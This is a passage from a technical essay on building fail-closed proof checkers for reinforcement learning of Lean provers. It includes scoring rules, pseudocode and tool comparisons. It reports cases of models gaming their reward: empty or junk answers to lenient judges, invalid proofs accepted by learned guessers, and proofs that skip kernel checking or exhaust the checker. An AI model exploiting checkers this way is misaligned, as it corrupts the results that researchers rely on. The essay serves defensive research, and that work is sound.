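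Models have exploited other unplanned faults. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge mathematical answers during training. After about 450 training steps, the reward diverged from a stronger judge's scores. The model being trained had learned to submit a single character such as "{", or long, meaningless text. In an experiment by Li and colleagues that the survey describes, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The runs differed only in their random seed, so whether the model found the fault during training depended on chance.

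Arunkumar V (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found a similar pattern in a task where a model must cite the reasons for a decision. One verifier checked only that the cited reasons were sufficient, so it accepted answers padded with irrelevant ones. Training against it brought the verifier's score to 0.94, while a true measure of the reasons fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The test set had only 96 cases, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

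These experiments suggest that the drift is most likely when runs that end in a certain way always pass and honest proofs rarely succeed. They support the example with f = 0.05 much less strongly if that 5% is spread evenly over all no-verdict runs. None of the experiments used Lean, and Egashira and colleagues list formal reasoning among the areas still to be tested.

### A prover trained on guessed verdicts

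There seems to be no published case of a prover learning to cause timeouts or crashes, so this remains a prediction. In the closest experiment, by Milikic and colleagues, the reward for an unfinished check was a guess.

Checking a batch of 1,024 proofs with 64 Lean workers took about seven minutes. A faster scheme used neural networks to predict the verdicts while Lean was running. After about 90 seconds, the harness kept the 43% of verdicts that Lean had returned and used the predictions for most of the rest. The main predictor combined two networks and accepted a proof only if both networks accepted it.

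The guesser got worse as training went on. It accepted 17.8% of invalid proofs at step 25, 25.7% at step 125 and 28.9% at step 250. Simpler guessers did much worse by step 250. One that used a single language model accepted 74.1% of invalid proofs, and one based on a small network called ModernBERT accepted 99.6%. Milikic and colleagues call this consistent with reward hacking.

The simpler guessers were lenient to begin with. Their published scores on a fixed set of other provers' proofs imply false-pass rates of about 41% for the language model and 69% for ModernBERT. Much of the 99.6% may therefore have been there from the start, though the rise is still large. Part of the rise could also have an innocent cause, since a better prover makes mistakes that are harder to spot.

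The guesser made f in the formula greater than zero. The queue, rather than the proof itself, delayed most of the unfinished checks. Only 3.5% of proofs needed more than 60 seconds, but 57% had no verdict after 90 seconds. The model therefore had little influence over c, but it could raise f by writing bad proofs that the guesser accepted. During training, f could rise well above an estimate made beforehand.

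With the main guesser, the rise in false passes did no visible harm to the final prover. When Lean checked every proof, this prover solved 62.2% of the miniF2F problems on the first try, compared with 62.4% for a prover trained only on Lean's verdicts. The real verdicts for 43% of the proofs may have limited the effect of the false passes during training. A harness that passes unfinished checks also supplies real verdicts, but it will supply fewer and fewer if the model learns to write proofs whose checks don't finish.

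### A tic-tac-toe player that exhausted its opponents' memory

A precedent from outside theorem proving dates from 1997. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects stories from researchers whose evolving programs found unexpected solutions. One story comes from a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin, where the final project was a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board.

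One entry evolved by trial and selection, and its encoding of moves let it play extremely far from the centre of the board. Selection favoured opening with such a move because it won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match under the tournament's rules.

The evolved player's moves determined how much memory its opponents used, and the rules counted their crashes as wins for the player, so f was 1. The player could win this way without understanding its opponents' memory. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because a single move could win the game immediately, whereas a prover has to produce a whole proof that exhausts the checker in a way that the harness mishandles. This anecdote shows that blind search can find this kind of solution, but not how often it does.

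### What Lean users expect

In May 2025, shortly after the DeepSeek case, Lean users debated whether better checking would be enough. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025) argued that a model that explores enough will find any flaw in its proof checker, and that the reward will then teach it to use the flaw. On this view, researchers face an arms race, and nothing in the usual set-up would alert them when the checker failed.

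Jason Rute doubted that there would always be another bug. He argued that there is little left to attack if the code that has to be right is small and experts have inspected it closely. With good shared standards, he thought, such problems should become rare, apart from "some sort of ingenious exploit" such as a real bug in the kernel. GasStationManager conceded that Rute's plan might be enough for now, but pointed out that some users also need to trust code outside the kernel, such as the compiler that runs Lean programs.

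Rute's optimism seems justified to me for missing verdicts, because one short rule in the harness can set f to zero. Stricter checking alone will not do this, and because it takes longer, it can produce more unfinished runs, as comparator did in the AXLE tests.

A public wager from 2026 concerns flaws that are much harder to find. Two formal-methods specialists bet $256 on whether someone will publish, within a year, a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that fools experts for at least 48 hours. The proof must pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time on it. The flaw can be a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean itself.

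The specialist betting that this will happen has a background in security and argues that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and will do so with Lean too. The other specialist, who writes and reviews extensions to Lean, also expects models to cheat but thinks the community will catch them sooner. Exploits tend to be brittle and to need conspicuous code. A recent fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, relied on a kernel bug, but Lean rejects its faulty definition when someone writes it as ordinary source code.

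Both sides therefore expect cheating but disagree about how quickly people would notice it. The argument for quick detection assumes that experts study a single proof with many tools, and nobody does that for the thousands of proofs in a training step. A timeout that a harness scored as a pass could not settle the bet, because the bet requires a proof that passes comparator.

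## How to score a run that gave no verdict

Once a harness stops counting a missing verdict as a pass, it needs another way to handle unfinished checks. It can score the proof zero, leave the proof out of the training update, repeat the check, or repeat it with more time and memory. None of these options rewards the model for exhausting the checker, but they differ in what they teach the model and in how many valid proofs go uncredited.

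### Scoring zero or leaving the proof out

The simplest rule is to score the run zero. This teaches the model that a proof has to finish within the limits as well as be valid, but it also penalizes valid proofs that are slow. Suppose the model writes four proofs of a theorem. One is valid and quick, one is valid but times out, and two are invalid. Under GRPO, the quick proof gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, so the update discourages the slow valid proof as much as the invalid ones.

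If the harness leaves the slow proof out, it calculates the mean and standard deviation from the other three. The quick proof then gets an advantage of +1.41, the invalid ones get −0.71 each, and the slow one gets zero. An exactly average proof would also get zero, so leaving a proof out treats it as average. That is fair if the check stopped because a cloud company took back the machine, but too generous if the proof itself used up the checker's time or memory, because a proof that was going to fail scores better by never getting a verdict. The incentive to avoid a verdict is weak, since a valid proof that finishes still scores better than one that times out.

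In expert iteration the two rules come to the same thing, because the model trains only on the proofs that passed.

### A timeout that scores better than a rejection

A reward rule can give timeouts no credit and still slightly favour them over rejected proofs. Kim and Yun score each tactic as well as the whole proof. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the rest score −0.1. In a proof that times out, every tactic scores 0. A tactic's advantage is its score minus the share of the theorem's four proofs that passed. If all four fail, that share is zero, so the update penalises the tactics in the rejected proofs but not those in the timed-out proofs.

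There is no sign that the model took advantage of this. The average length of its proofs stayed stable during training, though length is only a rough guide to checking time. The penalties are also small and apply only to the first token (a word or part of a word) of each tactic.

It is safer to give a proof that exhausts the checker's time or memory the lowest score that a rejected proof can get. If slow proofs get any more credit than that, the model can produce more of them without any mathematics in them. A proof that timed out may still be valid, whereas a rejected proof certainly contains an error. When Milikic and colleagues allowed more time, 58% of the slow proofs that finished were valid. A score between 0 and 1 would therefore be a better estimate of what a slow proof is worth, but only for the slow proofs the model writes now.

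### What the time limit teaches

When a timeout scores zero, the length of the limit affects what the model learns. Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean, a prover with 7 billion parameters, under four different limits:

- **5 seconds** gave the worst results. Even fairly simple proofs often ran out of time, so too few attempts earned a reward.
- **10 seconds** did much better, and sometimes better than 30.
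- **15 seconds** gave the best balance across two benchmarks. With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 59.2% of miniF2F, up from 56.7% before this training, and 19.0% of ProofNet, compared with 19.1% before.
- **30 seconds** did much better than 5, but sometimes worse than 10 or 15.

A shorter limit can beat a longer one, even though the longer limit accepts every proof that the shorter one does. According to Kim and Yun, this is because discarding overly complex proofs pushes training toward shorter, more efficient ones. Their models write Lean without commentary, so a longer output takes longer to check and has more room for errors. They suggest that a model trained on concise proofs also does better on new problems.

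This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The scores at 15 seconds have standard deviations of up to 0.8 points, and the largest gain from training was 2.5 points, so chance may explain some of the ordering among the 10, 15 and 30 second limits. The best limit will also differ between provers. These models could write at most 1,024 tokens per proof, and a prover that writes longer proofs would probably need more time.

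A short time limit can reject valid proofs, mostly those that rely on heavy computation, such as a large case check or a difficult call to `grind`. For example, the official kernel needs 25.8 seconds of processor time, excluding elaboration, to check the valid test file `grind-field-kernel-cancel` from Lean Kernel Arena, so it would time out under a 15-second limit. The independent kernel nano-lean is 12 times as fast on the same file and would finish in about 2 seconds.

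In Milikic and colleagues' tests, at most about 2% of all attempts were valid proofs that a 60-second limit would have lost. Losing a slow proof does little harm to training if the model also finds a quick proof of the same theorem. But if every valid proof it can find is slow, the whole group of attempts scores zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem.

A time limit in seconds allows less work on a busy machine, and speed tests by Dos Santos and colleagues suggest how much less. Multiplying their times by the number of processor cores gives about 2.2 seconds of one core's time per proof with 8 cores, and 3.2 seconds with 64. Some of the difference may be server overhead, but anyone who picks a time limit should still measure how long valid proofs take on a fully loaded machine.

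### Running the check again

Repeating a check under the same limits makes sense if the machine caused the failure, but not after a heartbeat timeout, because Lean will nearly always stop at the same place.

Repeating a check after a wall-clock timeout gives the proof another chance to run on a fast machine. A proof that finishes in time on 30% of the workers has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three tries, so retries loosen the limit. The Gleam Chess Tournament's *New prizes, new rules, and new Dockerfiles!* (2025) describes the same problem in a contest between chess programs. A competitor noticed that a program could use up to 15 seconds on one move by timing out and getting a retry. The organizers added a rule that makes a program forfeit the match instead.

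Repeating the check with a higher limit recovers valid proofs but takes a lot of processor time. At Milikic and colleagues' rates, 35 of every 1,000 proofs run past 60 seconds. Giving each of them another 600 seconds would take up to 21,000 seconds of processor time and recover at most about 20 valid proofs. In the same time, one could check more than 6,000 proofs like those in Dos Santos and colleagues' test. If every timeout automatically gets the higher limit, that becomes the real limit, and the model will learn to write proofs that use it.

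A larger budget is easier to justify on a benchmark, which has only a few hundred problems and is meant to measure whether the prover solved them. It can also be worthwhile during training for theorems that have no other proof yet. Dos Santos and colleagues raised both the time and memory limits for their speed test. They already knew the proofs were valid, so a timeout would only have spoiled the measurement.

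### Faults of the proof and faults of the machine

A proof that uses up its heartbeats or memory should score zero. A preempted machine or a broken network connection is not evidence about the proof. Scoring these random faults as zero mostly slows learning, but it also creates a small bias against proofs that take longer to check.

Some large training systems are designed to lose machines all the time. *Running Lean at Scale* describes the proof-checking service at Harmonic, the company behind Aristotle. The service runs on preemptible machines in Google's cloud, which are the cheapest available but can be taken back at any time. At its peak, while Harmonic's system worked on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the service ran Lean on nearly 500,000 processors at once.

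Harmonic rebuilt the service several times, partly because of lost connections. The first networked version tied each connection to one machine, so a disconnected client had to reconnect to the same machine. Connections also dropped when Google had not reclaimed anything, and Harmonic never found a single cause. The second version still had these dropouts, plus a new kind caused by its network protocol, which limits how many requests one connection can carry over its lifetime.

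In the third version, a central router sends each request to any machine with a free processor. The machines connect to the router themselves. When a connection closes, the router treats that machine as broken or shut down and can give its unfinished requests to another. The new machine can run them without anything from the old machine because each request carries the Lean state it needs, which Harmonic compresses to about 8% of its original size.

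Reassigning the work is clearly right when a machine is preempted. But if a proof uses so much memory that the whole machine stops responding, the router detects the same closed connection as after a preemption and sends the proof to a second machine, which then fails too. Harmonic's design probably makes this uncommon because its software runs Lean as a separate process, so the surrounding program should still be running and able to report an ordinary Lean crash.

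Running each proof in its own process with its own memory limit is the best way to find out why a run gave no verdict, because a small supervising program outside that limit can survive the crash and record the exit code. Recording the cloud company's preemption notices and the processor time each proof used also helps. A check that spent 59 of its 60 seconds computing was probably slow in itself.

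A proof can stall a run even when processor use is low. It can fill the memory and leave the machine waiting for its disk, or it can include Lean code that puts the process to sleep. A harness should therefore count the run against the proof unless there is evidence the proof could not have produced, such as a preemption notice or a network fault that also hit unrelated jobs.

### Why retries need a cap

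When there is no such evidence, a second run helps find the cause. Suppose machine faults interrupt 1 check in 200 at random, and 1 proof in 200 always crashes its worker. After one lost connection, the two explanations are about equally likely. If a second run on another machine also loses its connection, the chance that the proof is the cause rises to about 99.5%.

This calculation assumes that machine faults are independent, which isn't true when a cloud company reclaims hundreds of machines in one region at once. The second run is better evidence if it starts a few minutes later or in another region.

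Without a cap on retries, a proof that crashes its worker will do so every time it is rerun. If each run lasts a minute, one such proof causes 1,440 crashes a day, and each crash also interrupts any other proofs that worker was checking. The Harmonic article does not mention a limit on retries. With 1 random fault per 200 checks, a cap of two runs would leave only about 1 sound proof in 40,000 without a verdict, and a cap of three would leave about 1 in 8 million.

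A cap also matters if the harness still has a small fail-open fault. Suppose a proof always exhausts the checker. The harness recognizes 99% of these endings and retries, but mistakes the other 1% for a pass. The chance of a false pass after at most n runs is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

The chance of a false pass is 1% for a single run, about 3% for three and 9.6% for ten. Each run that the harness handles correctly leads to another retry, in which the fault could occur. With unlimited retries, the proof is certain to pass eventually.

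Retrying unfinished checks can undo much of the benefit of a low error rate. In the earlier example of a small leak, 6.2% of unsolvable problems appeared solved after 64 attempts. If the harness runs each unfinished check up to three times and the extra runs never reach a verdict either, the figure rises to 16.7%. A team should therefore fix the scoring code before it adds retries.

### From cause to score

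The table applies these rules to training. In every row, if a retry ends in a real verdict, the score for that verdict replaces the one in the last column.

| What happened | Likely cause | Next step | Score if there is still no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean reports a heartbeat or recursion limit | Proof | None | 0 |
| Lean exceeds a memory limit set for this proof | Proof | None | 0 |
| Lean crashes in the proof's own process | Proof, sometimes through a bug in Lean | None | 0 |
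| Wall-clock timeout, processor busy throughout | Proof | None | 0 |
| Wall-clock timeout, processor mostly idle | Unclear | Retry alone on another machine | 0 |
| Preemption, with a notice on record | Machine | Retry on another machine | Leave out |
| Network or storage fault that also hit other jobs | Machine | Retry after the fault clears | Leave out |
| Import fails before the proof starts | Machine or harness | Retry in a new process | Leave out |
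| A shared worker dies during several proofs | One of the proofs, or the machine | Retry each proof alone | 0 |
| Lost connection or hang, with no cause on record | Unclear | Retry alone on another machine | 0 |

If a pipeline also scores individual tactics, "0" should mean the lowest score a rejected proof can receive, for the reason Kim and Yun's rule illustrates.

For the three rows marked "leave out", a benchmark's developers should instead fix the fault and rerun the check until it gets a verdict or the proof itself exhausts the limits. Each problem counts toward the published result, and the developers can feasibly rerun a few hundred checks.

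### "Declined" in the Lean Kernel Arena

Lean Kernel Arena reasonably treats a crash or timeout as neither right nor wrong. It ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, then by how fast they check Mathlib. It uses the number of declined tests only as the last tie-breaker.

The effect is clearest for overfull, a checker written in the typesetting language TeX. It declines 50 of the 150 valid proofs and 17 of the 97 invalid ones, but never gives a wrong answer. It therefore ranks above lean4lean, which wrongly rejects seven valid proofs, even though lean4lean can check all of Mathlib and overfull cannot.

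This suits the purpose of the arena, which is to find out whether a checker's verdicts are reliable. Someone whose checker declines a proof can try another one, but a wrong acceptance may go unnoticed. The rule also lets people enter checkers that are unfinished or have little computing power. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "evmlean"* describes one that runs on the virtual machine of the Ethereum blockchain and declines any file that exceeds its resource budget. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, that checker declines any declaration it does not support, to avoid falsely rejecting it. (It still wrongly accepts two invalid proofs, and the arena ranks it accordingly.)

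A checker can also decline a test for reasons other than a flaw in its logic. Joachim Breitner, who maintains the Lean Kernel Arena, explained in the arena's thread on the Lean chat in February 2026 that lean4lean was declining tests after he had moved some of them to a newer version of Lean. A score that counted those as wrong answers would have been a poor measure of lean4lean's logic.

A benchmark of provers that used the same rule, leaving out unfinished checks, could rank a weak prover above a strong one. Suppose one prover solves 60 of 100 problems and Lean rejects its other 40 proofs. A second prover solves only the 10 easiest problems, and its other 90 proofs make the checker run out of time or memory. The first prover would score 60% and the second 100%. Lean Kernel Arena's dummy checker is the extreme case. Its page on the site counts all 151 tests as declined and lists its scores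 for valid and invalid proofs as 0 out of 0.

The arena's maintainers know the right answer to nearly every test before a checker runs, but nobody knows in advance whether a prover's proof is valid. The prover can also influence whether the check finishes. It could avoid a rejection by putting a huge calculation before the faulty step, so that time runs out before Lean reaches the error. A prover benchmark should therefore keep all 100 problems in the total, count the 90 with unfinished checks as unsolved, and report how many checks didn't finish.

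## How to build a check that passes only on positive evidence

A harness that passes everything except known failures will eventually pass a failure it wasn't built to detect. It is safer to start every attempt at zero and change the score only after the checker has confirmed a proof of the right theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician describes applying this rule by hand to Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Their computer ran out of memory while compiling it, so they told Anthropic that they couldn't make any claim about the proof yet. The code later compiled on a borrowed machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

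### The procedure in code

Here is the same rule for a harness. The limits of 60 seconds and 8 gigabytes are only examples.

```
STANDARD = {"propext", "Classical.choice", "Quot.sound"}

def proved(task, attempt):
    folder = new_empty_folder()
    run = compile_in_sandbox(folder, attempt, seconds=60, gigabytes=8)
    if run.exit_code != 0 or run.reply_id != attempt.id:
        return False
    theorem = find_theorem(folder, task.name)
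    if theorem is None or theorem.statement != task.statement:
        return False
    if not theorem.axioms <= STANDARD:
        return False
    replay = kernel_replay(folder, task.name, seconds=60, gigabytes=8)
    return replay.exit_code == 0

score = 0
try:
    if proved(task, attempt) is True:
        score = 1
except Exception as problem:
    log(problem)
```

Only the last line of `proved` can return `True`, so an exception or a forgotten case leaves the score at 0. In a loop over many proofs, `score = 0` has to be inside the loop, or a proof can keep the previous proof's score. The test uses `is True` because Python treats any non-empty reply as true, including `{"okay": false}`.

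The table shows what each step catches, and what would still get through if a harness relied on that step alone.

| Step | Catches | Misses on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Start from "not proved" | Exceptions, forgotten cases, old success flags | Any later test that passes too easily |
| Run in isolation with fixed limits | Results from earlier runs, crashes caused by other proofs, endless hangs | Every fault in the proof; a timeout still needs a score |
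| Require exit code 0 and a complete reply | Crashes, memory kills, timeouts, lost machines, ordinary errors | Handwritten `sorry`, `#exit`, the `apply?` bug |
| Find the named theorem | The `apply?` bug, `#exit`, timeouts that leave no theorem | A theorem stored with `sorry`, a changed statement |
| Compare its statement with the original | An easier theorem under the same name | `sorry`, since the unfinished original matches itself |
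| List its axioms | `sorry` from any source, invented axioms | A changed statement, a theorem stored without a kernel check |
| Replay it through the kernel | A theorem stored without a kernel check | An empty file, `sorry`, bugs in the kernel |

### Isolation and a complete reply

Using a new folder for each attempt prevents the harness from reading a compiled file left by an earlier attempt. *Lake*, the Lean Language Reference's manual for Lean's build tool, requires, among other things, that no `.lake` folder (where the tool keeps its build results) exist before comparator is used.

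The sandbox is necessary because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, so a submitted file could alter the original statement or the harness's records. Comparator uses a Linux program called bubblewrap, which hides the user's home directories, lets the submission write only to the `.lake` folder, and cuts off the network during the build.

The test `run.exit_code != 0` also rejects a process that is still running, because its exit code is `None`. The exit code has to come from Lean, not from `tee` or another program in a pipeline.

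The `reply_id` is a random label for the attempt. The supervising program, which runs outside Lean and its memory limit, writes the label last, so a reply that breaks off halfway has no label. A reply to another proof has the wrong label.

### The theorem and its statement

lean4checker can pass a file that doesn't contain the theorem, which is how it missed the `apply?` bug. As Mario Carneiro pointed out in May 2025, in a discussion that Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, began, a well-formed compiled file "could just be empty". The harness therefore has to look for the theorem by name in the compiled file or environment from the current run.

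This lookup has to come before the axiom test. Some valid theorems depend on no axioms, so a harness can't require a non-empty list. But an empty set is a subset of every set, so if the code returned an empty set for a missing theorem, `theorem.axioms <= STANDARD` would be true and the missing theorem would pass. Similarly, when the code loops over the names of several theorems and an earlier mistake has left that list empty, the loop finishes without running any tests and the task passes. The harness should therefore reject a task that names no theorems.

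The harness has to compare the two statements after elaboration, along with every definition they use, because statements with the same text can mean different things. In an example from Rute, one line makes + mean multiplication on the natural numbers, and the next proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The example passes the build, lean4checker and `#print axioms`. The harness should also compile the original statement separately, where the model's code can't change it.

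A strict comparison can also reject valid proofs. Thomas Zhu reported a few such cases with the AI system Seed-Prover, in which a standard header, `open Classical`, changed how Lean read the statement. His team inspected those cases by hand. Using the same header for the original and the submission should avoid this problem.

The original must also state the right theorem, and no tool can confirm that. According to Xena's post, OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

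### The axioms and the kernel

If a model submits the original file unchanged, with its `sorry`, the file compiles, the theorem exists and its statement matches, so only the axiom test rejects it. The same test catches a `sorry` that Lean inserted after an error or a timeout. The harness should collect the axioms from the stored proof with its own code, because a submitted file can change what `#print axioms` displays.

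Replaying the proof catches theorems that the kernel never checked, for instance because the file turned off kernel checking with the option `debug.skipKernelTC`. But the replay can also crash or run out of memory, like the first check. The Lean Language Reference tells users of lean4checker to run it and "check that no error is reported". This works for a person watching the terminal, who can see that the replay died, but a harness that only looks for reported errors will pass a replay that the operating system killed.

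*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a version of the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator. This version is designed to abort if something corrupts its memory, whereas an ordinary kernel might give a wrong answer. This makes the kernel safer only if the harness doesn't count an abort as a pass.

### Would comparator have caught the `apply?` proofs?

Comparator takes a challenge file, which contains the original statements, and a solution file, which contains the submitted proofs. A configuration file lists the theorems to check. According to The Lean Language Reference, a pass establishes that every listed theorem in the solution proves the same statement as in the challenge. A solution that is missing a listed theorem can't meet that condition. This suggests that comparator does address the `apply?` bug, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues give it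 as an example of something comparator does not address, because the bug "operated below the tactic layer".

Before comparator's release, Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, listed known ways to fool Lean, including crashing it so that it never adds the theorem to the environment. Henrik Böving, comparator's developer, replied that the tool reads the compiled solution, and "if something is not in there we also don't believe it".

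I think the audit is wrong about the verdict comparator would give. The bug made Lean skip the theorem, and comparator checks the file Lean writes afterwards, so it doesn't matter at which layer the theorem disappeared. The audit is right in the narrower sense that comparator doesn't repair Lean. On an affected version, the same proof would still produce a clean log, and any harness that reads only the log would wrongly accept it.

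This conclusion is based on comparator's design, not on a test with DeepSeek's proofs. Comparator appeared after Lean's developers fixed the bug. The closest direct evidence is that Rob Lewis's autograder, which also looks up theorems by name, caught the missing theorem. Running any current version of comparator on a solution file with the theorem deleted would be a quick test.

The protection depends on the list of names. Lean has a simpler command, `lake check`, which replays a whole project and checks its axioms but takes no list of theorems. If the target theorem is missing and the rest of the project is sound, `lake check` should exit with code 0. It is useful for checking a finished library, but it can't score an attempt at a particular theorem.

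### What the existing tools check

| Tool | Finds the named theorem | Compares statements | Checks axioms | Replays through a kernel | Time and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lean4checker | No | No | No | Yes | No documented limits |
| Lewis's autograder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through comparator | Running out of memory gives "inscrutable errors" |
| SafeVerify | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for imported files | No documented limits; any failed check gives a non-zero exit code |
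| comparator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with extra kernels if requested | No documented limits; exit code 2 if the check could not run |
| Kimina Lean Server | Left to the harness | Left to the harness | Left to the harness | No separate replay | Adjustable limits for both |
| AXLE's `verify_proof` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate replay | Timeout after 120 seconds by default, 900 at most; separate error types for time and memory |

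Unlike the others, Kimina Lean Server is mainly meant to run many proofs quickly. Dos Santos and colleagues announced it as "a simple verifier for reinforcement learning pipelines". A harness that uses it has to apply the acceptance rule itself.

The autograder grades homework on the teaching platform Gradescope and now confirms its verdicts with comparator. The phrase "inscrutable errors" comes from the setup instructions in *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, which ask for at least 3 gigabytes of memory. Students can ask their teacher about a strange error, but in a training run the harness has to be able to classify it.

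For comparator, exit code 0 means the proof was accepted, 1 means it was rejected, and 2 means the check could not run. The harness should give a point only for 0. The other two codes are less reliable for explaining a failure. For `lake check`, the manual lists a failed build under code 1, so a build that ran out of memory may look like a rejected proof. Both commands have a `--json` option that reports the outcome of each step, which helps the harness decide whether to retry. If the harness's own time limit kills comparator, the harness gets no final report.

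A harness can misread even a tool that checks everything. *SafeVerify*, by GasStationManager, can save its results as a list with one entry per theorem, and each entry has a field called `failureMode`. The value `null` means success. Consider this code:

```
passed = all(item.get("failureMode") is None for item in results)
```

A check that only looks for failures in `failureMode` correctly passes a list in which every entry succeeded, but it also passes an empty list or an entry with no `failureMode` field. Requiring exit code 0 and one complete entry for every expected theorem fixes both problems.

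SafeVerify also expects the user to compile the proof first, with a command that writes `submission.olean`. If Lean crashes during that step, SafeVerify may instead check a `submission.olean` left over from an earlier proof. The pseudocode prevents this by using a new folder.

AXLE's command-line program returns a non-zero exit code for an invalid proof only when run with `--strict`. A script that relies on the exit code without that option could therefore pass every proof. According to Axiom Math, the `permitted_sorries` setting of `verify_proof` lists theorems that may remain unfinished, and AXLE ignores errors and unapproved axioms in those theorems. A training pipeline should therefore leave this setting empty.

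Comparator can run additional kernels that the user names in its configuration file, and it treats exit code 0 as acceptance. A script that wraps a kernel should therefore return the kernel's exit code. If the script ends by copying a log file, it can exit with 0 even if the kernel crashed.

### When a strict check fails a valid proof

Requiring several kernels to accept a proof protects better against a bug in any one of them, but one unsupported feature can then block a valid proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives an example from November 2026. Two of the extra kernels included with Lean 4.36.0, con-leche and con-ron, exited with code 2 because they did not support one of the type definitions in the proof. A newer version of con-leche accepted the whole proof.

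Comparator's `--paranoid` option requires every kernel included with Lean to accept the proof, so the older versions would have prevented a pass. Sutherland instead published a configuration that names only kernels able to process this proof. Leaving out a kernel is reasonable when it has declined a proof, but nobody should leave one out because it rejected a proof.

Another kernel, lean4lean, reached its default step limit on five of the proof's 175,187 files. It accepted all five when Sutherland raised the limit. Two other checks were still running when the page went up, and Sutherland listed them as having "no verdict yet". A pipeline's records should be this explicit, even though its score can only be 0 or 1.

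### The cost of a strict check

In May 2025, Rute proposed checking proofs at several levels. The fastest check reads the output of an editor or REPL, and the slowest rebuilds everything and sends it through an independent checker. Fast checks would run first. Training would use a stronger check with precompiled libraries if it was quick enough, and the full check would run nightly or weekly and on final results. If a strict check rejected something that a faster one had accepted, the team would have found a bug or an exploit.

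The Seed-Prover team has used a similar approach. In a discussion Rute started, *Does anyone use Comparator?* (2025), Zhu described a "crude check" for benchmark results, which required no errors, no `sorry` warnings and no axioms beyond the three standard ones. For final submissions, the team also compared the proved statement with the original.

| Check | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| AXLE's `verify_proof` on a one-line proof | 0.16 seconds |
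| Kimina Lean Server, average over 9,419 proofs | about 3 seconds of one core's time |
| comparator on a proof of an Erdős problem, 2025 | 20 seconds on one core |
| con-leche on all of Mathlib | about 100 seconds on eight threads |
| Official kernel on all of Mathlib | 33.7 minutes and 9.9 gigabytes |

These figures come from different proofs and machines, so they show only rough sizes. The last one is from Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*. It seems to conflict with the 20 seconds for comparator, since Böving said comparator rechecks Mathlib too. The likely explanation is that comparator exports only the named theorems and their dependencies, which for most proofs are a small part of Mathlib. A log another user posted shows comparator exporting one theorem and the three standard axioms.

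Böving guessed that a check would have to take about a second or less to be useful in training, and Jannis Limperg pointed out that expensive graphics processors sit idle while Lean runs. But Rute noted that only proofs that build need the strict check. If 30% of a batch of 1,024 proofs passed the fast check, the 307 strict checks would take about 96 seconds on 64 cores, at 20 seconds each. Milikic and colleagues needed about seven minutes to check a batch of that size with 64 workers, so strict checking would add less than a quarter to that time.

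The real running time would probably be longer, because Böving used a fast desktop processor and 64 checks running at once compete for memory. Comparator also runs out of time on some proofs, as it did in the AXLE tests. I would still measure how long it takes to strictly check every apparent success before ruling that out.

Böving also described making comparator faster by treating each theorem from a trusted library as an axiom, so that the kernel doesn't have to check its proof again. This is safe only if the model can't change the library. Böving didn't want to offer it as an official fast mode, because "passed comparator" would then have more than one meaning. Rute and Limperg thought people would build fast versions anyway, and that these would be safer if they used official code.

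### The gap between the two levels

A strict check on final results corrects the published score, but by then the model has already learned from the weaker check used during training. Rute warned that without a good, fast checking tool, training would teach models to exploit flaws in the parts of Lean outside the kernel, and nobody would notice. In Rute's example, a model learns that the tactics accepted its proof but the kernel rejected it, so it disables the kernel check.

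Even a nightly check can come too late. At seven minutes per training step, a model gets about 200 updates a day, and two of the models in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments began to cheat within 100 updates.

Joachim Breitner, who created con-leche, is less worried about deliberate attacks on the kernel. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he reports that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to. This is reassuring about deliberate cheating, but the DeepSeek case did not require any intent to cheat.

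A fast check can still catch missing verdicts, because reading an exit code and looking up a theorem take almost no time compared with compiling the proof. AXLE's example took 0.16 seconds, including the statement and axiom tests. The fast check should therefore include every step except the independent replay and, if the team lacks the resources for it, the full sandbox. The main remaining risk is that a proof manipulates Lean itself.

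A team can narrow the gap further by choosing which proofs get the strict check during training. Under GRPO, a false pass does the most damage when few other proofs in its group pass, so a team can start with the passes in those groups. In a batch of 1,024 proofs, split into 64 groups of 16, checking every pass with comparator would take about 40 seconds on 64 cores even if all the groups had two passes each. Proofs that a team saves for expert iteration can also get the strict check, since nothing has to wait for the result.

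For published results, the strict check should include a second kernel. The Lean Language Reference records kernel bugs, since fixed, that could make comparator accept an invalid proof unless the user had turned on an outside kernel such as nanoda. *Lean Eval*, a benchmark based on comparator, counts a problem as solved only if comparator accepts the proof, and it requires both the official kernel and nanoda to accept it.

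The strict check will sometimes time out on a proof that the fast check accepted. If the harness then falls back on the fast result, the model can bypass the strict check by writing a proof that takes too long to replay. The attempt should score zero unless a retry of the strict check finishes and accepts the proof.

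## How to test a pipeline and watch it during training

A harness designed to follow the right rule can still contain a path that returns 1 after a crash. Most crashes are rare, so ordinary use may not reach that path for weeks. Causing crashes on purpose before training starts is a quicker way to find it.

### Causing each failure on purpose

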